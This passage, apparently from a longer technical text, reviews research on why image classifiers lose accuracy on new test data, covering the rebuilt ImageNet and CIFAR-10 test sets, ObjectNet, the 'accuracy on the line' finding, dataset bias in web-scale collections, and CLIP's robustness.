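The better CIFAR-10 classifiers lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on the new test set, which Recht and colleagues describe as greater robustness, but their error rates grew by a larger factor. A company that pays for each mistake would pay almost three times as much with the best CIFAR-10 network as it would have predicted from the old test.

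### Three possible causes

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts. Let Q be the distribution that the original test pictures came from and Q′ the distribution that the new ones came from. Then

old test error − new test error = (old test error − error under Q) + (error under Q − error under Q′) + (error under Q′ − new test error)

The last part is random variation in which pictures ended up in the new test set. This can't explain a drop of 11 points, because with 10,000 pictures the 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval at most two.

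The first part is the effect of reusing the old test set. Researchers often try many settings and keep those that score best on the test pictures, so a score can rise because a classifier suits those particular pictures. Later classifiers come from more rounds of this tuning. If it had inflated the scores much, progress on the old pictures should have brought less and less progress on the new ones. The team instead found these approximate relations, in percentage points:

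CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each additional point of accuracy on the old pictures came with more than one additional point on the new ones. This is evidence against the most worrying kind of overfitting, but tuning could still have inflated every classifier's score by the same amount. To check that, the team would have needed more pictures from exactly the original distribution, such as a second test set the original collectors had kept hidden, but they knew of none.

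That leaves the middle part, the distribution gap, as their leading explanation. Although the team followed the original procedure closely, the new pictures differ systematically from the old ones and are probably slightly harder. The team suspects that small differences in the annotators' judgements caused this. They could not say which features made the pictures harder, but suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as candidates.

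### How annotator agreement changes the score

The ImageNet workers often disagreed about whether a picture showed the class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who say its proposed label is correct. A clear photograph of a throne will have a selection frequency close to 1, while a photograph of a wooden chair that might be a throne will have a lower one.

Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates, each with a different rule for selection frequency. They also looked through each set and removed mislabeled pictures.

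| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten pictures with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the first and last sets. The convolutional networks tested spanned about the same range, excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it. Choosing a different cut-off for agreement therefore changed accuracy about as much as several years of work on the classifiers did.

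The first row is puzzling because accuracy fell by almost 12 points even though the matched set was slightly easier, as measured by average selection frequency. The old test set's average was 0.71 in the same experiment.

### Noise in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching caused much of this drop. A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would accept it, which nobody can observe. Recht and colleagues estimated it from only about ten workers per picture, so their estimates were noisy.

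An invented example shows why the noise doesn't cancel out. Suppose 80% of workers would accept a clear picture and 50% a doubtful one. Clear pictures make up 90% of the old test set, which people have already filtered, but only 25% of the new Flickr candidates. A clear picture has about a 30% chance of being accepted by exactly eight of ten workers, and a doubtful one about a 4% chance. By Bayes' rule, about 98% of the old pictures with this result are clear, compared with only 70% of those from Flickr. Their true frequencies therefore average about 80% for the old set and 71% for Flickr, although the measured frequency is 80% for both.

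Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simple version of the problem. If the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1, matching with n workers per picture gives a mixture:

n / (n + α + β) × the old test set's distribution + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × the candidates' distribution

Here α and β describe the candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set still follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. Adding workers reduces that share, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero.

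To check this on the real data, the team showed the old and new ImageNet test pictures to 40 workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures were higher than in the original experiment, perhaps because the team paid workers more and screened them, but the order had reversed. The team also repeated the matching on the original data with five workers instead of ten. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if the explanation is right.

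They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would have been if the true frequencies had matched. Weighting the new pictures by their remeasured frequencies reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because those frequencies were still noisy, the team applied a standard statistical correction for the remaining bias, which reduced the drop to 4.6. A more detailed model of the true frequencies put the drop at 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By that estimate, the mismatch accounts for 8.1 points of the original drop, or about 70%.

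The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the pictures, from overfitting to the old test set, or from a bias that the correction doesn't account for. For example, some workers accept more pictures than others whatever the class, and the old pictures had to satisfy the original workers as well as the new ones. The correction also lowers the slope relating old to new ImageNet accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, which weakens the argument against overfitting. Gains on the old test set still carry over to the new pictures, but no longer clearly by more than one for one.

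This account identifies the condition that changed, which is how many pictures people find doubtful, but it doesn't raise the classifiers' actual scores on the new pictures. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports the account with a different measure, based on how far a network's predictions for a picture spread over several classes. It finds more pictures with widely spread predictions in the new test sets it examines, and identifies them as a major source of lost accuracy. The change was accidental in the ImageNet study, but a company can easily encounter the same change in use, because its camera photographs the ambiguous boxes along with the clear ones.

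### ObjectNet and deliberate variation

Recht and colleagues tried to keep every condition the same, but Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, deliberately varied the room, the camera angle and the object's orientation. They hired Mechanical Turk workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 orientations to use. It chose these at random, so a frying pan was as likely to be photographed in a bedroom as in a kitchen.

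The app described most objects in a few words without showing a picture, because an example might have led workers to choose similar-looking items. An animated box on the screen showed them how to turn the object. The team collected 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and removed about half. In 23% of the pictures, workers who didn't have the object had photographed a screen instead. The team told reviewers to keep difficult pictures unless they clearly broke the rules. The final set had 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

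On those 113 classes, six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people averaged about 95% when asked which objects were present.

Barbu and colleagues report that ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. These figures probably overstate the effects, because the team ranked the backgrounds by accuracy separately within each class before averaging over the classes. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 for each background. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy was 29% on every background. Its measured accuracy on groups of 40 pictures would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of four groups would beat the worst by about 15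 points on average. The same problem affects the team's finding that accuracy returns to nearly its ImageNet level on the best-performing conditions, since they used the results to identify those conditions.

Their retraining experiment doesn't have this problem. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet pictures and tested it on others. With eight training pictures per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. In an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. A few examples are usually enough for a network to adapt to the look of a new dataset, but here they didn't prepare it for the other combinations of room, angle and rotation.

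Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argues that comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet was unfair. Most ImageNet pictures show a single object, often in close-up, while many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered room. ObjectNet gives each picture only one label, so if a picture labelled "mug" shows a mug on a table beside a chair, the answer "chair" counts as wrong. Allowing five guesses helps, but the network could still name five other objects in the room.

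Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on the full pictures, and 10 to 15 points higher than the full-picture scores Barbu and colleagues had published. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Accuracy was still substantially lower than on ImageNet, and Borji concludes that ObjectNet remains a hard test. He also found many pictures that people struggle to recognise.

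Part of the drop therefore comes from small objects and cluttered scenes rather than the three conditions that ObjectNet controls. Whether that part should count depends on the intended use. It should count for a kitchen robot, which has to recognize a mug in clutter without a hand-drawn box around it. If another program finds each object first, the cropped score is more relevant, though hand-drawn boxes will usually be better than the program's.

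In the tests by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT, a later network, got about twice as many ObjectNet pictures right as ResNet-50. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), the paper that introduced the network, also reports a clear improvement when Borji's boxes isolate the objects. These results are too old to describe current systems.

### Whether the ranking survives

A common defence of benchmarks is that people mainly use them to choose between classifiers. If every classifier loses accuracy but the ranking at the top doesn't change, people can still use the old test set to choose the best one.

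The rebuilt test sets support this defence. In the full ranking of 65 ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet stayed 64th and ResNet-152 stayed 21st. The winner on the old pictures fell to third and the fourth-placed classifier rose to first, but this hardly matters, because the two had differed by only 0.4 points on the old pictures and both scored 72.2% on the new ones. On ObjectNet, too, networks with higher ImageNet scores generally did better.

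Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far this pattern extends in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple older methods to large networks, and measured each one's accuracy on test pictures from its training distribution and on pictures from a different distribution. They plotted the two accuracies against each other.

The plots use a transformed scale, because accuracy can't go above 100% and a straight line in ordinary percentages would eventually do so. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. The probit scale replaces an accuracy α by Φ⁻¹(α), so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, Miller and colleagues found relations of the form

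Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

where u and v are the same for all the classifiers in a plot. The published ImageNet scores show how precise this can be. A line through AlexNet and the best network has u = 0.94 and v = −0.305. From ResNet-152's old accuracy of 78.3%, it predicts a new accuracy of 66.7%, and the measured value is 67.0%. For VGG-19, another well-known network, it predicts 62.0%, and the measured value is 61.9%.

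The scale also affects the argument about overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a line through the best and worst scores in the first table has a slope of 1.69 in percentage points but almost exactly 1 on the probit scale. The larger slope in percentage points is therefore mostly due to the limit at 100%. Better classifiers keep their lead, but they aren't less sensitive to the change of pictures.

In the following table, R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for.

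| Training pictures | New test pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another test set collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The matched set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Automatic wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet | Cameras at new sites | 0.881 |
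| Automatic wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 0.536 |

Changing the amount of training data from the original source, the length of training or a network's size moved classifiers along the line but not off it. This regularity is surprising because the theoretical limits on error in new conditions allow two classifiers with the same accuracy in the old conditions to have very different accuracies in the new ones.

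Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce the line. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and that the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). This is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ is below s. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then Z + τ is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The classifier's accuracy is therefore

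Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill, so the accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. If the second set is harder but its difficulties vary as much as the first set's, the slope is 1 and every classifier's accuracy drops by the same amount on this scale. Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

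The model assumes that the same pictures are difficult for all classifiers. The simplified parcel example in the last section breaks this assumption. Its night pictures were hard only for a classifier that relied on shadows, so no single measure of difficulty could describe them.

### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues found a similar example in Camelyon17, a medical dataset in which a classifier has to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. The training patches come from several hospitals and the new test patches from another, which stains and scans its samples differently. Among classifiers with about 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals, accuracy on patches from the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Averaging each type of classifier's results over ten training runs didn't remove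 this variation. Artificially altering the training images reduced it considerably but didn't eliminate it.

A model's score on the original test set may be a poor guide to its score on a new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report several datasets on which higher accuracy in the original conditions went with lower accuracy in new ones. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They also criticise the usual practice of comparing training methods by keeping only the version of each that scores best on the original distribution. Where the relation is inverse, this discards the versions that would have done best in new conditions, so the published comparison omits them.

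The skin-lesion classifier is an example of how such a reversal can arise. Relying on surgeons' ink marks can raise its score on the collected pictures but lower its score on patients without ink.

Noise in the data, the subject of *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), could have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of the depot's boxes have a red returns sticker, and staff label all of these as damaged although half are intact. A classifier that judges the cardboard perfectly and ignores the stickers scores 95% on the collected test, because 5% of the labels are wrong. One that has also learned to label every box with a sticker as damaged scores 100%. Against a trained inspector's labels, the first classifier scores 100% and the second 95%.

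An average can also hide reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of pictures on which classifiers with higher original accuracy did worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the new test pictures, in benchmarks where, as usual, classifiers with higher original accuracy did better on the new pictures overall.

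Suppose that 600 of 1,000 new pictures have ordinary backgrounds and 400 have misleading ones. An older classifier correctly classifies 70% of the first group and 50% of the second, while a newer one correctly classifies 90% and 30%. The newer classifier is more accurate overall, at 66% compared with 62%, but it is worse for anyone whose pictures mostly resemble the second group.

A computer search over many possible groups will find some reversals by chance, so it matters that the groups were often large and that their pictures shared recognisable content. According to MIT IMES's article about the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the team also separated out the pictures that classifiers most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking difficulty for a misleading clue.

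The choice of benchmarks may explain why the upward line is so common. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the label changes enough to make that reliance harmful. They derive conditions under which this happens and show that the strong upward relation should then disappear. Most leading benchmarks still have it, so by this argument they don't test for shortcuts effectively.

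That doesn't show how often harmful changes occur in practice. The upward line could be common in benchmarks because such changes are rare, or because few collectors have looked for them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends building tests around events that changed the conditions for outside reasons, such as a pandemic. Those tests would provide better evidence.

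### A ranking and a forecast

Benchmark scores are fairly good evidence for choosing between classifiers when the gap between the scores is large and the new pictures differ from the old ones mainly in difficulty, as with the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 sets and the later satellite pictures. They are much weaker evidence when a clue that some of the classifiers rely on could fail under the new conditions, as at the new hospital in Camelyon17. A buyer can't tell from the old scores alone which situation applies.

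The test score alone isn't enough to predict accuracy in use. ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 points on one new set of correctly labelled Flickr pictures, gained two on another, and lost more than 40 on ObjectNet. The straight line can't predict accuracy in a new setting by itself, because u and v differ from one setting to the next. Estimating them requires testing several classifiers on labelled pictures from the new setting, but a company with those pictures could simply test its own classifier. The line is mainly useful to someone who has already measured many classifiers in both settings and wants to predict the result for another of the same kind.

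Small differences between scores are risky even for ranking classifiers. Suppose the parcel company could buy a rival classifier that scores 98% by day, compared with 97% for its present one. With 30% of parcels arriving at night, a one-point lead by day makes up for a deficit of only 2.3 points at night. The company would therefore do better with the rival only if the rival's night accuracy is above about 57.7%, compared with 60% for the present classifier. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained typically varied by about 2.4 points on pixelated pictures, which is slightly more than that deficit.

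## Whether larger and more varied datasets close the gap

The parcel company could try to solve its problem by buying pictures from a dozen other firms with different cameras, buildings and working hours, hoping that each firm's collection fills gaps in the others. More daylight photographs from the same depot would hardly help. Computer vision researchers have also collected more widely, and their datasets have grown from thousands of pictures to billions, mostly from the web.

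### Telling datasets apart

If two datasets were random samples of the same visual world, nobody could tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros used this idea in 2011 to test 12 well-known datasets. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each dataset to name a picture's source. On new pictures, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

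Part of this result is unsurprising, because some of the datasets covered cities and others the countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from images in five datasets. The classifier identified the source dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars differed between datasets. ImageNet's, for example, were often racing cars.

They then measured how much such differences affect object recognition by training a classifier on each of six datasets and testing it on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain the object above the others. A random ranking would have scored about 5%, because 50 of the 1,050 test pictures contained the object. For cars, the classifiers averaged 53.4% on new pictures from their own dataset and 27.5% on the other five.

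Results for a single dataset can mislead because some test sets are much easier than others. The table shows the average precision of classifiers that detect people.

| Dataset | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on the others | Trained on the others, tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 16.1% | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| LabelMe | 26.6% | 11.5% | 12.3% |
| PASCAL | 20.7% | 27.1% | 13.2% |
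| ImageNet | 20.7% | 33.9% | 13.1% |
| Caltech-101 | 99.6% | 25.0% | 46.7% |
| MSRC | 78.4% | 29.8% | 45.0% |

The classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher, on average, on the other five datasets than on ImageNet itself. That average is high because of Caltech-101 and MSRC, where it scored 76.7% and 61.0%; on the other three it scored between 8.9% and 11.8%. On each of the six datasets, the classifier trained on that dataset scored higher than the average of the classifiers trained on the other five.

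This objection applies less to the fall from 53.4% to 27.5% for cars. Both figures are averages in which every test set has equal weight, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Without Caltech-101, by far the easiest dataset, the averages would be 44.6% and 24.7%.

Torralba and Efros also worked out what a training picture from one dataset is worth on another. A LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL car when they tested on PASCAL. They estimated that raising the score of a PASCAL car detector by about ten points would take ten times its 1,250 examples. With LabelMe examples instead, the number needed is

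1,250 × 10 / 0.26 ≈ 48,000

At best, a training picture from another dataset was worth 0.91 of a picture from the dataset used for testing. For tests on Caltech-101, pictures from other datasets were worth nothing. The company should therefore expect pictures from other firms to help less than the same number from its own cameras, and it can't know how much less without testing.

### Web-scale collections

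Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test on datasets built to be large and varied. Their main test used YFCC (100 million pictures from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from across the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from a general web archive). They trained a network on a million pictures from each. It named the source of new pictures correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

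As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise small training sets perfectly, but on new pictures it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Random samples from one collection have no systematic differences, so the 84.7% must reflect such differences between the three real collections.

They also tried all 20 combinations of three collections from a group of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them, and the other four all included both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same web archive. These are also the two largest of the six, but their similarity is more likely due to their common source than to their size.

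What the network detected is harder to establish. Liu and He recoloured, blurred or shrank the pictures, or added noise to them, in both training and testing. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy was 68.4%, so they concluded that the network relied on more than faint traces of image processing. They also used its internal features in a simple classifier, which recognised ImageNet objects correctly 27.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% using features from an untrained network. The network had evidently learned something about content, though standard ways of learning without labels reached 68% or more.

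### Original size as a clue

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that networks in this test mostly detect a picture's original size. Each collection has its own typical sizes. Developers resize all pictures to one standard size before training, but resizing leaves slight traces that depend on the original size, and blurring or recolouring may not remove them.

To test this, the researchers gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels square, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 pixels square, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

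The two researchers then shrank every real picture to 112 pixels square before enlarging it to the standard 224. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%, which is still more than twice the accuracy expected from guessing. Shrinking also destroys real detail, so the missing traces may not explain the whole drop.

Their third test is less convincing. They shrank each picture to the standard size, enlarged it again and took the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences alone were right 88% to 89% of the time, which Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute to traces of resizing. But the differences also contain the picture's finest detail, including the edges of objects. In the work on invisible patterns described earlier, networks recognised half of ImageNet's pictures from fine detail alone, so the networks in this test could still be using content.

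To measure differences in content, the researchers used DINOv2, a network trained to describe a picture the same way however it is cropped or recoloured. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into three groups without any information about which collection each picture came from. They then matched the groups to the collections in whichever way gave the most correct answers.

| Method | Pictures assigned to the right collection |
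|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Clustering the DINOv2 descriptions | 47.0% |
| Simple classifier trained on the same descriptions | 66.9% |
| DINOv2 with its final stage retrained | 85.7% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou describe the clustering result as close to chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content. The same procedure worked well on data with clear categories, scoring 81.8% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It also seems unaffected by picture resolution. When they increased the resolution of DataComp pictures with another program, clustering could not separate the new versions from the originals (50.0%), but a simple classifier trained on the same descriptions told them apart 76.6% of the time. Part of the 66.9% in the table may therefore also come from resolution.

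Clustering also has a weakness, because it finds only the most prominent groups. Suppose one depot photographs its parcels by day and another by night, and both handle equal numbers of boxes and envelopes. An algorithm asked for two groups might separate boxes from envelopes. Each group would then contain equal numbers from both depots, so the match between groups and depots would be 50%, no better than chance, even though the lighting is completely different. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between two and ten groups, and the match stayed weak. That makes a large hidden difference less likely, but clustering would still miss a difference too subtle to form its own groups. They acknowledge that the result depends on what DINOv2 can represent.

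The researchers did find differences in content among the correctly grouped pictures. Those from CC mostly showed people, clothing or indoor scenes, those from DataComp looked commercial, and those from YFCC mostly showed landscapes, streets or vehicles. In each collection, about 85% of these pictures fitted the theme. The researchers chose the themes after looking at correctly grouped pictures, so this figure isn't an independent test of them.

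The naming test is therefore strong evidence that the collections differ but weak evidence of how. Clustering gives a rough and probably low estimate of the difference in content. Neither method shows how much accuracy a classifier would lose. A difference in image size can still do harm even if it is unrelated to content, as the metal token did in the pneumonia X-rays. If most damaged parcels pass an old camera with low resolution, a classifier can use traces of the original image size to predict damage.

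Liu and He came closer to measuring a drop in performance by training networks on one collection and testing them on another. The networks had to recognise that two altered versions of a picture came from the same original. On every collection, the network trained on that collection did best. A network trained on the same total number of pictures, drawn equally from all six collections, had the lowest average loss, 1.87, compared with 1.91 for the best single collection. Variety therefore helped even without more data, but the improvement is small, and these losses can't be converted into accuracy at naming objects.

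### More training data on ordinary new pictures

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The natural tests used unaltered pictures, such as video frames and the images in ObjectNet and the rebuilt ImageNet test set. The synthetic tests used pictures that software had blurred or otherwise changed.

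A classifier that scores higher on old pictures usually scores higher on new ones too, so the team separated this general improvement from robustness. They defined the effective robustness of a classifier f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A classifier's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy expected from its score on the old ones. The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to the scores of ordinary classifiers. Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 90% on the old pictures usually score 80% on the new ones. A classifier that scores 90% on the old pictures and 83% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

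Most techniques designed to make classifiers robust gave little or no effective robustness on new natural pictures. Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points. One network trained on 300 million pictures at Google gained 1.1 points, which reduced its drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same pictures lost 0.2 points.

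The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Extra training data added as much as 29.1 points there, although again not for every model. The rebuilt ImageNet set differs only subtly from the old one, whereas the images in ImageNet-R are in a completely different style. A large web collection is likely to include many paintings and sculptures.

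Taori and colleagues also checked whether synthetic tests could replace natural ones. Effective robustness to a range of artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet set. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes, predicted natural results better than others, but none predicted them consistently. The parcel company could darken its daylight photographs with software and test the classifier on those, but a good result would be weak evidence that the classifier works on real night photographs, which also have different shadows, reflections and camera noise.

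### CLIP and the pictures it had already seen

These results predate CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained in 2021 to match 400 million pictures with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on the ImageNet categories. It did unusually well on test sets designed to differ from the pictures that ImageNet classifiers are trained on.

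For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained versions of CLIP on about 200 million web pictures plus ImageNet. One version recognised 68.7% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures and 50.2% of ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same objects. A network trained on ImageNet alone that scores about the same on the ordinary pictures can be expected to recognise only about 14% of the drawings.

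Variety in the training pictures appears to be a major reason. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Fang and colleagues compared possible causes, including captions and the training objective, and found that the training pictures played a key role. They also cite Nguyen and colleagues, who found that mixing two sources gave a level of robustness between the levels each source gave alone. This fits with Liu and He's result. A mixture can have the best average over many test sets and still do worse on any one of them than the single source best suited to that test set.

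The web contains many drawings, so those in ImageNet-Sketch may not have been new to CLIP. About 3.1% of them had near duplicates in LAION-400M, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, while 0.04% had near duplicates in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was right on 69% of the drawings with near duplicates in LAION-400M and on 35% of those with no similar picture there.

To see how much this mattered, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every web picture that resembled a test picture more closely than any picture in ImageNet's training set did. They then retrained CLIP from scratch. The table gives its accuracy.

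| Pictures removed from training | ImageNet | Drawings | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| 8.3 million similar to the test drawings | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| 12.4 million similar to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on drawings fell by about five points but stayed about 30 points above the level expected of an ImageNet network. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. However, the team had left many other drawings in the training data, so the network had seen drawings of other animals even if it had never seen one much like the dog in the test.

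Several of the same researchers addressed this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They trained a classifier to separate natural pictures from renditions such as drawings, and used it to extract 57 million natural pictures from LAION-400M. When they trained CLIP on these alone, it did significantly worse on renditions. They conclude that CLIP originally did well on renditions because its training data included them.

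The two studies are compatible because the first removed only particular combinations of object and style from the training data, while the second removed the style entirely. If CLIP is a guide, the parcel company might not need to photograph every kind of package at night, since night photographs of envelopes and tubes might help a classifier with boxes at night. But hundreds of millions of daylight photographs would be a poor substitute for having some night photographs. The analogy is imperfect because darkness hides information that a good drawing keeps.

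### Distortions that are rare on the web

If the web contains most ordinary conditions, researchers need unusual pictures to test a web-trained network on conditions missing from its training data. The standard test, ImageNet-C, applies effects such as blur, noise and simulated weather to ImageNet pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures with similar effects in the web dataset LAION, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a web-trained network can handle conditions it has not seen.

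The researchers designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with unrelated image patches, which they call stickers. They applied each distortion at five strengths and tested 58 networks on 16 broad categories. They compared the networks with 19 students in a laboratory, who saw each picture for up to 2.5 seconds.

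The best networks matched or outperformed the best students on most distortions. They did far better on pictures covered by stickers, geometric shapes, or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The students did better than every network on the strongest version of one distortion, which broke the picture into bent vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had done much better than networks in tests of this kind. Li and colleagues see the result as real progress in handling unexpected input.

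They also trained one large network on distorted pictures to check that the task was solvable. The network had already been trained on two billion pictures from the web and on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
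| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The network could do the task once it had suitable examples, so its lower accuracy before the extra training was mostly due to not having them. Missing conditions lowered its accuracy by 10 to 43 points, even though it had already trained on two billion pictures. The team suspects that the extra training may have taught it peculiarities of the artificial effects, so the accuracy figures after that training are better read as an upper limit than as a target. Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between results on synthetic and natural tests, so the size of these losses is also a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall in real fog or with a new camera.

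Networks and people made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how much the two sets of errors fell on the same pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the values ranged from 0 to about 0.4. An engineer who picks out difficult conditions by eye may therefore choose the wrong ones, even for a very accurate network.

The networks in these tests are no longer the newest. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. The distortions were difficult for both, though later models may do better.

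### What captions still leave out

Networks such as CLIP learn from captions as well as pictures, and a larger collection doesn't change how people write captions. Kamath and colleagues estimated that 0.1% of the captions in LAION state relative positions. At that rate, growing a dataset from 400 million captions to two billion increases the number of such captions from about 400,000 to about two million, but not their share.

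Whether the larger number would be enough depends on how a model learns. The ideal learner that Marty and colleagues describe adopts a rule only if the rule saves more bits than are needed to describe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule about position takes a million bits to describe and saves one bit on each caption that mentions position, and that one caption in a thousand does. The learner would need a billion captions to make up for the bits used to describe the rule. If new instructions to annotators tripled the share of captions that mention position, it would need only a third as many.

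Kamath and colleagues doubt that larger datasets alone will close the gap. Their comparison of annotators' instructions suggests that asking annotators for the missing facts is a cheaper remedy.

### Tables of data and a model's prior knowledge

A small company usually can't collect billions of examples, but it might be able to use what a model trained on them has learned. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues designed INCONVENIENT partly to test this idea on tables, where each row is a case and each column is a feature such as age or price. They took 200 public datasets and set aside half of each as an unbiased test set. From the other half, an algorithm picked training cases that made a chosen feature's effect look stronger, weaker or reversed.

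This produced 15,459 biased training samples. The team trained seven standard methods on them, and separately on unbiased data. In classification, the biased samples reduced AUC by 0.18 to 0.24 on average, depending on the method. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In tasks where the methods predicted a number, R² fell by 0.35 to 0.45. Choosing settings on held-out cases didn't prevent these drops, because those cases came from the same biased sample.

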